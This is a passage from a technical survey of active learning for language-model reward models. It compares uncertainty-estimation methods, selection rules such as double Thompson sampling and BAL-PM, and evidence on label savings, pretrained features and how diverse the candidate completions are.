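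Most of the comparisons may also have been about equally useful, in which case even perfect uncertainty estimates would have saved few labels. Gleave and Irving thought random selection might be a strong baseline because judging summaries is a fairly narrow task. They proposed measuring the best possible gain by repeatedly adding whichever labelled comparison most improved accuracy on held-out data, but left this for future work. The weak correlation shows that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, but without that measurement we can't tell whether better estimates would have beaten random selection.

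## Estimating what a language reward model does not know, 2024 to 2026

Several studies since 2024 have reported that choosing comparisons for language reward models, instead of sampling them at random, saves between a third and nine tenths of the labels. These studies estimated uncertainty differently from Gleave and Irving, but they also changed other things, such as the selection rule, the candidates or the measure of success. Most of their results therefore can't show that better estimates lead to better choices, though a few smaller tests within the studies come close to changing only the estimate.

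### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

Training a whole language model several times is expensive, so the newer methods fix most of the network and place the uncertainty in a small part of it:

| Method | What it treats as uncertain | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | The weights of several small networks on top of the language model | Usually the whole language model |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | Small corrections to the language model's weights, and a final layer | The original weights |
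| Laplace approximation | The weights of one final layer or one adapter | Everything else |
| Dropout | Which parts of the final representation the model uses | All the weights, once trained |

In an ensemble of heads, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector, called an embedding, which each head turns into a reward. A frozen language model has to compute each embedding only once. Such an ensemble is a simple kind of epistemic neural network, which takes an input called the index along with the text. Each value of the index produces a different reward function, so drawing values at random approximates drawing from a posterior over reward functions. In an ensemble, the index picks the head. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, and an online training algorithm from the same year both use epistemic neural networks.

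Heads trained on the same embeddings and labels could become nearly identical. To prevent this, training penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, so the heads tend to stay different where the labels provide little information. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. Without it, one head could score every answer five points higher than another, which would look like strong disagreement even though both heads predict the same choices.

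If shared weights were the only cause of poor uncertainty estimates, using multiple heads on a frozen model should make the estimates worse, because all the heads use the same features. The members of Gleave and Irving's ensemble could change their features during fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member adjust the features by keeping a large weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Adapters still take much more computing power than heads. *RewardUQ* trained eight adapters on models of up to 4 billion parameters, but 20 heads on models of up to 32 billion.

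The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats a weight as more uncertain the less a small change to it would reduce the probability of the recorded answers. The method approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the best-fit weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a whole language model, H would be too large to store. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes H only for its model's final layer, which has about 512 weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the approximation to LoRA adapters after training.

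With a frozen language model and a linear final layer, the reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features, as it was for the simulated car in 2017, but with hundreds or thousands of weights instead of five. H then has a simple form:

H = Σ p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ + λI.

The sum is over the labelled comparisons. For each comparison, ψ is the difference between the two answers' embeddings, and p is the predicted probability of either answer. The constant λ sets how close to zero the weights are likely to be before any labels arrive. The standard deviation of the reward for an embedding z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

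Das and colleagues leave out the factor p(1 − p), which lets them update H with little computation after each answer. As long as the features stay frozen, H then depends only on which pairs people saw, not on their answers. The "uncertainty" is therefore a measure of coverage, similar to the one in optimal experimental design. It can still work well. In an experiment on the sentiment of generated text, their learner was more accurate with 5% of the samples than random selection was with 40%, a label ratio above 8.

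Dropout also needs only one trained network. In *RewardUQ*, this is a language model trained by direct preference optimization, which fits the model itself to the comparisons and bases an answer's reward on how much more probable training has made it. Each prediction combines 20 runs, each with a random part of the final embedding switched off. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier evidence that dropout approximates the posterior poorly, which is consistent with its poor results in the study by Shin and colleagues. Zhou and Biyik's method confines a network's weights to a low-dimensional subspace and updates a Gaussian posterior there after every preference label. On simulated control tasks, it needed no more labels than four other methods, but they did not test it on text.

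### Finding the best of 100 answers

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest saving. In each round, the program drew 32 random prompts, and Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers to each. The learner picked two answers to each prompt, and a simulated rater chose between them. The rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It sampled each choice using the logistic model's probabilities.

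Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of picking the two answers:

- Passive exploration is the random baseline. It takes two random answers from Gemini Nano.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward network, with no estimate of uncertainty, and favours answers with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax draws 30 indices for an ensemble of ten heads. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, it computes the probability that the rater prefers the first answer under each index, and it picks the pair for which this probability varies most.
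- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes the answer that this head scores highest. It then draws again to get the second answer. If it gets the same answer, it redraws up to 30 times before picking the second answer at random.

Infomax is the maximum-variance rule of Christiano and colleagues. It differs from double Thompson sampling in how it treats poor answers. If all ten heads rate an answer near the bottom but give it different scores, infomax may select it for labeling, while double Thompson sampling almost never will, because no head scores it highest.

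The researchers tested each learner by having Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts and letting the learned reward model pick the best answer to each. The score was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passively chosen labels with about a tenth as many, and its advantage was larger at higher levels of performance. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

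The rarity of top answers in random pairs explains the ratio of 10 better than skipping predictable comparisons does. The test depends on telling the best few of 100 answers apart. A random pair includes an answer from the top 5% only about one time in ten, while double Thompson sampling asks about likely winners nearly every time. The simulated rater would give the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, so by the formula for annotator agreement, skipping predictable comparisons could explain a ratio of at most 1.3. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on all pairs, so the two results do not conflict.

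Cercola and colleagues also combine the search for good answers with the search for information. Their program picks the first answer by Thompson sampling, then scores candidates for the second by a weighted average of how good they look and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is. When they tuned the weights on a standard two-dimensional optimization problem, the program needed the fewest queries over 38 runs with equal weights.

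Boltzmann exploration also concentrates on promising answers, but it has no uncertainty model. It beat passive exploration but needed far more labels than double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues follow one test prompt for which the rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann learner ended up favouring the second. The double Thompson sampling learner's prediction for the first answer also fell below 50% at times, but its confidence interval still included higher values, and the prediction later recovered.

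That comparison changes both the selection rule and the uncertainty model. But the researchers also tried many temperatures and several other single-network rules, and none did better than Boltzmann exploration, so the missing uncertainty is a likely cause. Their test of ensemble size is better controlled because the rule stayed the same. Performance rose with the number of heads and levelled off at around ten. More heads might also have improved the average prediction, but one network and ten heads predicted single answers about equally well, so this probably explains little of the gain.

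They also checked whether the heads' disagreement was informative. Suppose half the heads give answer A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. For one rater, the ensemble gives A a 50% chance, as a single network might. For two raters who see the same pair, the ensemble predicts an 82% chance that they agree, while the single network predicts 50%. The ensemble did much better than the single network on groups of predictions that repeat the same comparisons in this way. Better uncertainty estimates therefore accompanied better selection, but this check alone does not show that one caused the other.

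A simulator produced all the labels, and the rater and the learner both used Gemini models. Human preferences may depend more than the simulated ones do on things that Gemini Nano's embeddings do not capture.

### Redundant comparisons in a batch

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving, but with a larger model and a different ensemble. They froze a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained an ensemble of heads on its embeddings. Choosing comparisons by information gain still did not beat random selection on the Reddit test set, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

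Melo and colleagues put much of the blame on redundancy. Their program selected comparisons in batches of 320 and retrained only after each batch, because retraining a language reward model after every answer is impractical. The pool had 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts. When a model is uncertain about one pair of summaries, it is often uncertain about other pairs for the same post, and all of these pairs keep high selection scores until the next update. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct, and some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch. Bıyık and Sadigh had met the same problem with batches of robot questions in 2018.

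The remedy, called BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety:

score = information gain + β · (log D − g(n)).

D measures how isolated a post is, as twice the distance from its embedding to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset. n counts the posts already selected within that neighbourhood, and g(n) rises by 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The added term estimates how much a post would increase the entropy of the selected set, meaning how widely the set spreads over the embedding space. It uses no human labels, and the program can update n after every pick without retraining.

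Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01. Suppose two pairs for the same post each have an information gain of 0.030, and a pair for another post in an equally dense region has a gain of 0.025. After the program picks one of the first two pairs, the other's score falls by 0.01, which puts it below the pair for the other post.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit test set and 68% fewer on the news summaries (label ratios of 1.5 and 3.1). With the two larger base models, the saving on Reddit was 31% to 33%. Melo and colleagues measured log-likelihood instead of accuracy, so the results reflect how well a model predicted the strength of people's preferences. With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM did about as well as a model trained on the full 92,858. Random selection might also have reached this level well before using the whole dataset, so this comparison does not establish a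 label ratio of almost 4.

### How much of the saving is coverage

Removing either the information gain term or the entropy term from BAL-PM made it worse on both datasets. The results are learning curves without a numerical breakdown. The saving in labels can't be divided neatly between the two terms, because on Reddit information gain saved nothing alone but helped once the entropy term kept the batch varied.

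A rough calculation suggests that coverage of different posts could account for much of the 33%. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the 14,000 posts, 8,000 random labels would cover about 6,300 of them. Random selection would need about 11,100 labels to cover 8,000 posts. Choosing a new post each time would require only 8,000, or 28% fewer, and no reward model. The real benefit would be smaller, since a second comparison for the same post also adds information. But this calculation ignores that BAL-PM also avoids posts similar to those already chosen.

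Other tests in the study also suggest that coverage helps. Improving only the entropy estimate reduced the number of labels needed on Reddit by about 20%. Adding the entropy term also improved selection by dropout and by a rule that picks extreme rewards.

Another test gives the most direct evidence on text that the kind of uncertainty matters. Melo and colleagues kept the entropy term but replaced information gain with total uncertainty about the answer, which includes the noise in people's choices, and the learner did much worse. A misleading score can do harm, so this result alone does not show that information gain adds anything to coverage. But the version with no uncertainty term also did worse than the full method, which is evidence that it does.

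### When the labels have a right answer

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, used an ensemble of heads to predict a different kind of label, whether each step of a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A model that judges solutions step by step is called a process reward model. QwQ-32B, a language model trained to reason, produced the labels by looking for the first wrong step. Training also updated the language model beneath the heads, unlike in the head ensembles above.

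The program ActPRM requests a label if it is uncertain about any step up to the first one it predicts to be wrong. A step counts as uncertain if the heads' average prediction is less than 95% confident or the standard deviation of the heads' predictions is above 0.005.

With labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the performance of training on the whole pool. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3 points lower on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. ActPRM's result may be slightly inflated because Duan and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and highlighted the best, but most of the other pairs also beat random selection.

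Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. The confidence criterion is close to least-confident selection, which had failed on summaries, and total uncertainty had also done badly in BAL-PM. The confidence criterion probably helped here because a step of mathematics is either right or wrong. A competent judge will usually reach the same verdict twice, so an unsure prediction mostly reflects a lack of training. With human preferences, an unsure prediction may just mean that the two responses are about equally good.

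Duan and colleagues also varied the number of heads while selecting by disagreement alone. Performance, averaged over three runs, improved with more heads up to about 32. As in the ensemble-size test of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the selection rule and the candidate pool stayed the same, which is evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself affected performance. But the extra heads were also part of the model being tested and might have improved it directly.

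In a larger experiment, ActPRM filtered about 1.06 million solutions and kept 53% of them. To test the filter, the researchers trained one model on 256,000 of the kept solutions and another on 256,000 from the whole pool. The first model was consistently better. About half of the second model's solutions would also have passed the filter, so even if the discarded solutions were useless for training, filtering could have raised the share of useful solutions by a factor of at most 1.9.

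### Which estimates are best

*RewardUQ* compares uncertainty estimates from head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation on a linear layer under the same conditions. The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The results can show which estimates score well, but because the researchers did not use the estimates to choose comparisons, they can't show which ones reduce the number of labels needed.

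Each method supplies a reward and an uncertainty for every answer, which together give an interval. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. A good model should be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, so *RewardUQ* ranks models by

score = C_right / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

Here a is the accuracy, C_right is the share of all predictions that are confident and right, and C_wrong is the share that are confident and wrong. A model with 80% accuracy, 40% confident right answers and 2% confident errors scores 0.42. If confident errors rise to 10%, the score falls to 0.20.

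The study also measures calibration in two ways. The first is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true, which was mostly below 0.10. The second is how far the observed frequency falls outside the upper and lower bounds on the probability. This was mostly below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. A low error on the second measure is easy to achieve, because bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error.

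These measures are only loosely related to how well a learner would choose comparisons. A learner that selects the most uncertain pair needs the pairs ranked correctly by uncertainty. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would change which predictions count as confident, but not that ranking. The intervals also treat the two rewards separately. For two nearly identical answers, both rewards may be uncertain by a full point while the difference between them is almost certainly zero. The intervals would then overlap, even though a label would teach the learner very little. *RewardUQ* also does not report the correlation between uncertainty and error across pairs, which reached only 0.36 in Gleave and Irving's test.

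The linear layer with a Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. The base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

Earlier training mattered most for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. On ordinary Qwen 3 models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the features. They improved greatly on Skywork models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better with such a base. But the Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so part of their advantage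 comes from labels collected before the experiment began.

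## Pretrained representations and the strength of random data

The simulated car's learner started with no information about the user's preferences. A language reward model starts with features learned from a vast amount of text, and some of those features track answer quality. If they capture most of what separates good answers from bad ones, a few hundred random comparisons may be enough to weight them. Actively selecting comparisons would then reduce the number needed only slightly.

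### What the features contain before any labels

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for preference information in models that had only been pretrained. They ran preferred and rejected answers from several datasets through the models and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers. The activations for the two groups mostly overlapped, but their averages clearly differed, and the difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels.

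They then trained linear probes, which predict the label from a weighted sum of the frozen network's activations. A probe on Llama 2 reached 78% accuracy on Nectar, a preference dataset that appeared four months after the model, so the model could not have memorised the labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses no human labels. It trains a linear head on the frozen features of a vision-language model, with altered captions in place of human comparisons, and still produces a strong reward model.

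The features may suit some people's preferences better than others'. On PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found the usual gap in a pretrained model, but the gap was much smaller or absent after developers trained the model on instructions and preferences. Random data may therefore be less efficient for learning preferences that differ from those the developers trained on.

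### How far 500 random labels go

With 500 labelled pairs and no selection rule, a probe on the small model Qwen 3 0.6B did about as well as a classifier that could also adjust the network through low-rank adapters:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Classifier with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Nectar | 75.3% | 85.5% |

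Galatolo and Beloucif next used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained a language model on those labels. This model won or tied about 77% of comparisons with its starting point when the probe was trained on 250 labels, and about 81% when it was trained on 500. Increasing the probe's training labels to 1,000 produced a smaller gain.

They also tested how many human labels direct training needs to beat a model trained on the output of a 500-label probe. Four of five models needed between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, and the fifth needed fewer than 1,000. For those four models, good features and a supply of unlabelled pairs therefore reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, which is more than most active methods have saved on text.

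The remaining room for improvement in accuracy is harder to estimate. On the Anthropic data the probes scored between 57% and 62%. Galatolo and Beloucif describe this as close to the ceiling because annotators agree only about 63% of the time, but a predictor can be right more often than two annotators agree. If 75% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, two people agree 62.5% of the time, while a predictor that always picks the majority answer is right 75% of the time. An agreement rate of 63% is compatible with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 63% to about 75%, so the remaining room could be one percentage point or more than ten.

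Performance also takes longer to level off when a whole reward model is trained on a broad task. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 29.0% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Training on randomly chosen pairs of answers, one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts, raised its score to 56.8%, and the best active selection rule raised it to 62.9%. Random selection therefore achieved 82% of the best rule's improvement. However, scores rose gradually as comparisons were added, and matching the full dataset without active selection still took about 40,000 comparisons, only a third fewer.

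### A linear reward again, with thousands of weights

When the reward model is a linear head on a frozen language model, D-optimal design applies directly to the differences between embeddings. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to direct preference optimization by treating its objective as linear in the last layer.

The difficulty is the number of weights. An embedding from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and one from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

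Each comparison gives information about one direction in this space, the difference ψ between the two embeddings. So 500 comparisons give no information about at least 1,804 of Gemma's 2,304 directions, and the posterior there equals the prior. If the 500 differences are linearly independent, some set of weights reproduces every answer, including the mistaken ones. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because doubling those weights always makes the recorded answers more probable. The constant λ in H, the matrix from the Laplace approximation, keeps the solution finite by pulling the weights towards zero.

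A posterior like this is still valid, but much of its uncertainty reflects the choice of λ. For a pair that differs only in an unexplored direction, the standard deviation of the reward difference is the length of ψ divided by √λ, whether or not that direction affects people's preferences.

### Effective dimension

What matters more than the number of weights is how many of them the data can teach anything about. One common measure is

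effective dimension = Σ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ),

where sᵢ is the information the answers have given about direction i. A direction counts as nearly 1 if sᵢ is far above λ and as nearly 0 if it is far below.

Suppose every ψ has length 1, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and λ is 1. After 1,600 random labels, the sᵢ add up to 400. If 20 of the 2,304 directions contain 99% of the variation between answers, each of those 20 has an sᵢ of 19.8, and the effective dimension is about 23. If the variation is spread evenly over all directions, the effective dimension is roughly 300.

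In the first case, random selection is hard to improve on. Each of the 20 strong directions has already received the equivalent of about 80 labels, and the other 2,284 directions hardly affect the ranking of ordinary answers. A D-optimal learner would still focus on the weak directions, because it weights extra information about a direction in proportion to 1/(sᵢ + λ), which is about 21 times higher for a weak direction than for a strong one. Those labels are largely wasted unless the weak direction represents something rare that people care about, such as a dangerous instruction in an otherwise good answer.

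There is some evidence that the effective dimension is low, meaning that a few dimensions preserve much of what matters for preferences. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained a network to compress each Llama 3.1 8B embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. They added noise to the 16 numbers to create artificial training pairs. Starting from 1,000 labelled pairs, a small head trained on the enlarged dataset beat fully fine-tuned models trained on text pairs generated by other methods. This does not show that 16 is the right number, because they also trained the network to keep preferred and rejected answers apart, and the head still used full-length embeddings.

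### Fisher information on the last layer

In *Reviving The Classics* (later published as *Active Reward Modeling*), Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) avoid most of the dimension problem by putting a small network between the embedding and the reward. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units, and they apply optimal design only to the outputs of the last hidden layer. The information matrix is therefore 64 by 64, and even their smallest batch, 125 comparisons, has more labels than the last layer has weights. They retrain the network after every batch, so its features adapt to the new labels while the language model stays frozen.

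Their score for a batch is the determinant of

Σ p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ.

They illustrate the factor p(1 − p) with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which tells you little about either player. For small batches, they add a constant to the diagonal to keep the determinant from being zero.

Finding the best 500 of 20,000 candidates exactly would require searching too many combinations. Shen and colleagues start with all the candidates included, calculate how much the determinant of the information matrix M would change with each candidate's weight, and keep the candidates with the largest effect. This effect is proportional to p(1 − p)·ψᵀM⁻¹ψ, which is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz quantity with an extra factor for noise. Two near-duplicate pairs get nearly the same score, so both can end up in one batch. This may partly explain why the method worked better with small batches and frequent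 retraining.

The experiments compared eight selection rules, including random selection, using embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's harmless and helpful prompts. An existing reward model supplied the labels. In the test, each learned reward model ranked 500 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and picked the best. The determinant rule and a version that also accounts for earlier labels did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the others. The results are learning curves over five runs and don't include a ratio of the labels needed under different rules.

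Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method works because the reward is already close to linear in the embeddings. If so, the property that makes random data efficient also makes the uncertainty estimate usable. The simulated labels may have helped too, because a reward model built on a language model is probably easier to predict from embeddings than human judgement is.

### Confidence width minus estimated margin

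Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that optimal design pursues the wrong goal. It tries to make every estimate precise, but a reward model used for ranking only has to get the sign of each reward difference right. Their rule scores a comparison by

D(ψ) − |w · ψ|.

Here w · ψ is the estimated margin, meaning the difference in reward between the two answers, and D(ψ) is the width of the confidence interval on either side of it. The score is positive when the interval includes zero, so the learner asks about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. With made-up numbers:

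| Pair | Width D | Estimated margin | Width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain size, clear winner | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Unclear winner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nearly identical answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A rule based only on width, like the one Das and colleagues use, picks the first pair. Uncertainty sampling, which is based only on the margin, picks the third, whose answer is close to 50/50. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the second.

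They illustrate the possible saving in labels with d comparisons that each test a different weight. Every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to find a weight's sign is proportional to 1 over the square of the weight. The width rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets about as many as the hardest one needs, for a total of about d/ε². Their rule stops requesting labels for a weight once its sign is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and their rule needs 200. Random selection would also spread its labels evenly, so it would need about as many as the width rule.

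This factor of 50 applies only if the goal is to get every sign right. At ε = 0.1, people prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. A reward model that gets this comparison wrong loses five percentage points of accuracy on 1% of the pairs, or 0.05 points overall.

In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a linear head on frozen Gemma 2 2B embeddings, using Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged results over 50 random train-test splits. They compared their rule with five baselines: random selection, uncertainty sampling, the width rule, D-optimal design and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold. They report that their rule was consistently more accurate than all five. They plot accuracy against the number of labels, but don't state how many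 labels the rule saved compared with random selection.

D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with the new rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the answers. Their version does use them through the factor p(1 − p), but this factor hardly changes while predictions stay near 50%. Effective dimension suggests another explanation. Once the strong directions are well covered, the determinant rewards exploring weak ones, even if they have little effect on which answer people prefer.

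The theory gives little assurance at this scale. The confidence interval requires ψᵀH⁻¹ψ, here without the λ term, to be at most 1/γ for every labelled pair, where γ is at least 64·d·ln 6. Weighted by p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, these values sum to d over the n labelled pairs. The largest unweighted value is therefore at least 4d/n, and the condition needs at least 4dγ labels. For 2,304 weights, this is more than two billion. On the Anthropic data, the interval's width is therefore a heuristic, and the evidence for the rule comes from the experiment.

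A second test measured whether better accuracy leads to better choices. Each reward model picked one of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. On average, the new rule beat every baseline at all three label budgets, with smaller gains against D-optimal design. Some confidence intervals included zero, so not every advantage is clear. The study also reports gains as a percentage of the baseline's gain over picking an answer at random, which can make a small difference look large when the baseline gained little.

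### Would the gains survive full fine-tuning?

Both studies support the idea that active selection works better when the posterior is tractable. This may not carry over to most reward models, because their features aren't frozen. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so a pair that was informative under the old features may be redundant under the new ones. Zhao and Jun froze the language model partly to keep such changes from interfering with the theory.

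The objection is weaker when labels are scarce. With 500 labels, the probe beat the adapter classifier on two of three datasets, so someone with few labels may reasonably prefer a frozen model. On Nectar, though, the probe was ten points behind, and better data selection may not close a gap that comes from the features.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* offers a partial test because it used an ensemble of heads on a frozen model to choose comparisons, then trained a separate reward model on them. Selecting by uncertainty alone beat random selection by 1.9 percentage points, just under the study's 2-point threshold for significance. The best rule, which selected pairs that might differ greatly in quality, beat random selection by 6.1 points, while double Thompson sampling scored 5.4 points below random. A gain can therefore carry over from a frozen selector to another model, but these results are not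 good evidence that the uncertainty estimate caused it.

A tractable posterior does not guarantee gains from active learning either. Melo and colleagues used heads on a frozen model, and selecting data by information gain alone still did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries.

### Separating strong features from bad uncertainty

Random data could be hard to beat because pretraining has left little to learn or because the learner cannot tell which comparisons would help. For online training, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) favours the first explanation. Gleave and Irving suspected that pretraining causes the second problem by making ensemble members too alike. Among the classifiers Tamkin and colleagues tested, only the pretrained ones gained from active selection, which is evidence against a simple version of the first explanation.

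A direct test would vary the features and the uncertainty estimate separately. The features could come from an untrained network, a pretrained language model and a model already trained as a reward model. For each set of features, researchers would fit a linear head to a large dataset, treat it as the true reward and simulate answers from it, with the same average noise in all three cases. Each set could then represent its true reward. Otherwise, weak features would raise the final error, which by itself lowers the label ratio.

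New heads would then learn from comparisons drawn from the same pool, chosen either at random, by information gain estimated with an ensemble, or by information gain computed from many posterior samples. The posterior is log-concave for a linear head, so accurate sampling is feasible even with thousands of weights. If strong features explain the small gains, the label ratio should fall towards 1 as the features improve, even with accurate sampling. If poor uncertainty estimates explain them, accurate sampling should save many labels on pretrained features where the ensemble saves few.

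A linear head also makes it practical to search for the most useful comparisons, a step that Gleave and Irving left for future work. Retraining a head takes seconds, so researchers could try thousands of candidates at each step and estimate how many comparisons any selection rule could save. Fine-tuning whole reward models on the comparisons chosen in each condition would then show how much of that saving remains when the features can change.

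## How much the candidate completions differ

Even with good features and a reliable posterior, a learner can choose only among the available comparisons. The optimizer for the simulated car could construct two trajectories that differed almost only in the feature in doubt. A language-model pipeline usually samples a few completions of a prompt from one model and picks two.

### The best of 120 pairs

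Sixteen completions make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Suppose 16 answers to a medical question differ only in how cautious they are, in even steps. The learner assigns equal probability to people wanting more caution or less, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. If two answers are x points apart in reward, then under either hypothesis the higher-reward answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The information gain from comparing them is 1 bit minus the binary entropy of that probability.

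| Gap between highest and lowest reward | Best pair (bits) | Average pair (bits) | Difference (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0160 | 0.0033 | 0.013 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

With a gap of 30, a label on almost any pair is enough to identify the right hypothesis, so choosing the pair gains nothing. With a gap of 0.3, a label on the best pair gives as much information as five labels on average pairs, but even that is little. Becoming 95% sure takes about 60 labels on the best pair and about 290 on random pairs. After 20 labels, the learner's favoured hypothesis would be right about 75% of the time with the best pair and about 62% with random pairs. An experiment with only a few runs could easily miss that difference.

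Similar completions therefore do not by themselves push the label ratio to 1. They make every label less informative. They also make the best pair harder to find, because the learner has to rank pairs whose values differ by hundredths of a bit.

The ratio falls when answers differ in many ways at once. Suppose 16 answers vary independently and equally in 100 features, and the learner is equally unsure about every feature. When rewards are close together, a pair's value is roughly proportional to the squared distance between its answers. The 16 answers form 120 pairs, and the largest squared distance among them is only about 1.4 times the average.

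### How alike sampled answers are

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts that have many good answers. It counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A trained classifier made these judgements, and the paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

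GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. Llama's smallest model gave 6.7, its 70-billion-parameter model 2.5 and its 405-billion-parameter model 3.2. When asked five times for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight people named eight different cars. Newer models can be just as repetitive. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

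When some completions are duplicates, it helps to select which pairs to label, but the selection may not need to be active. If 16 answers fell into groups of 12, 3 and 1 duplicates, only 51 of the 120 pairs would compare different answers. A duplicate filter could skip the other pairs without estimating the reward, giving up to 2.4 times as many useful labels as random selection. Only three kinds of comparison would then remain for active selection.

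### Why training on rewards narrows the output

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the repetition to the training objective. A model can maximize reward by putting all its probability on one answer, even if several tie for best. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two answers that people like almost equally and a third that they dislike. Ideally the model would write the first two about equally often, but reward maximization keeps only the one that is slightly ahead.

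In practice, training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution is then

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. At β = 0.1, the model writes the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. At β = 0.02, it writes the first more than 99% of the time. A larger β preserves more variety but also more of the starting model's faults.

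The narrowing can reinforce itself when a model trains on its own fresh answers, because less varied answers become less varied training data. Lanchantin and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced diversity more in this online form than with a fixed dataset. To counter this, they built training pairs with a rare answer from the good ones as the preferred response and a common answer from the poor ones as the rejected response. On a task of inventing characters, this produced up to 45.6% more diversity than online DPO, with better quality.

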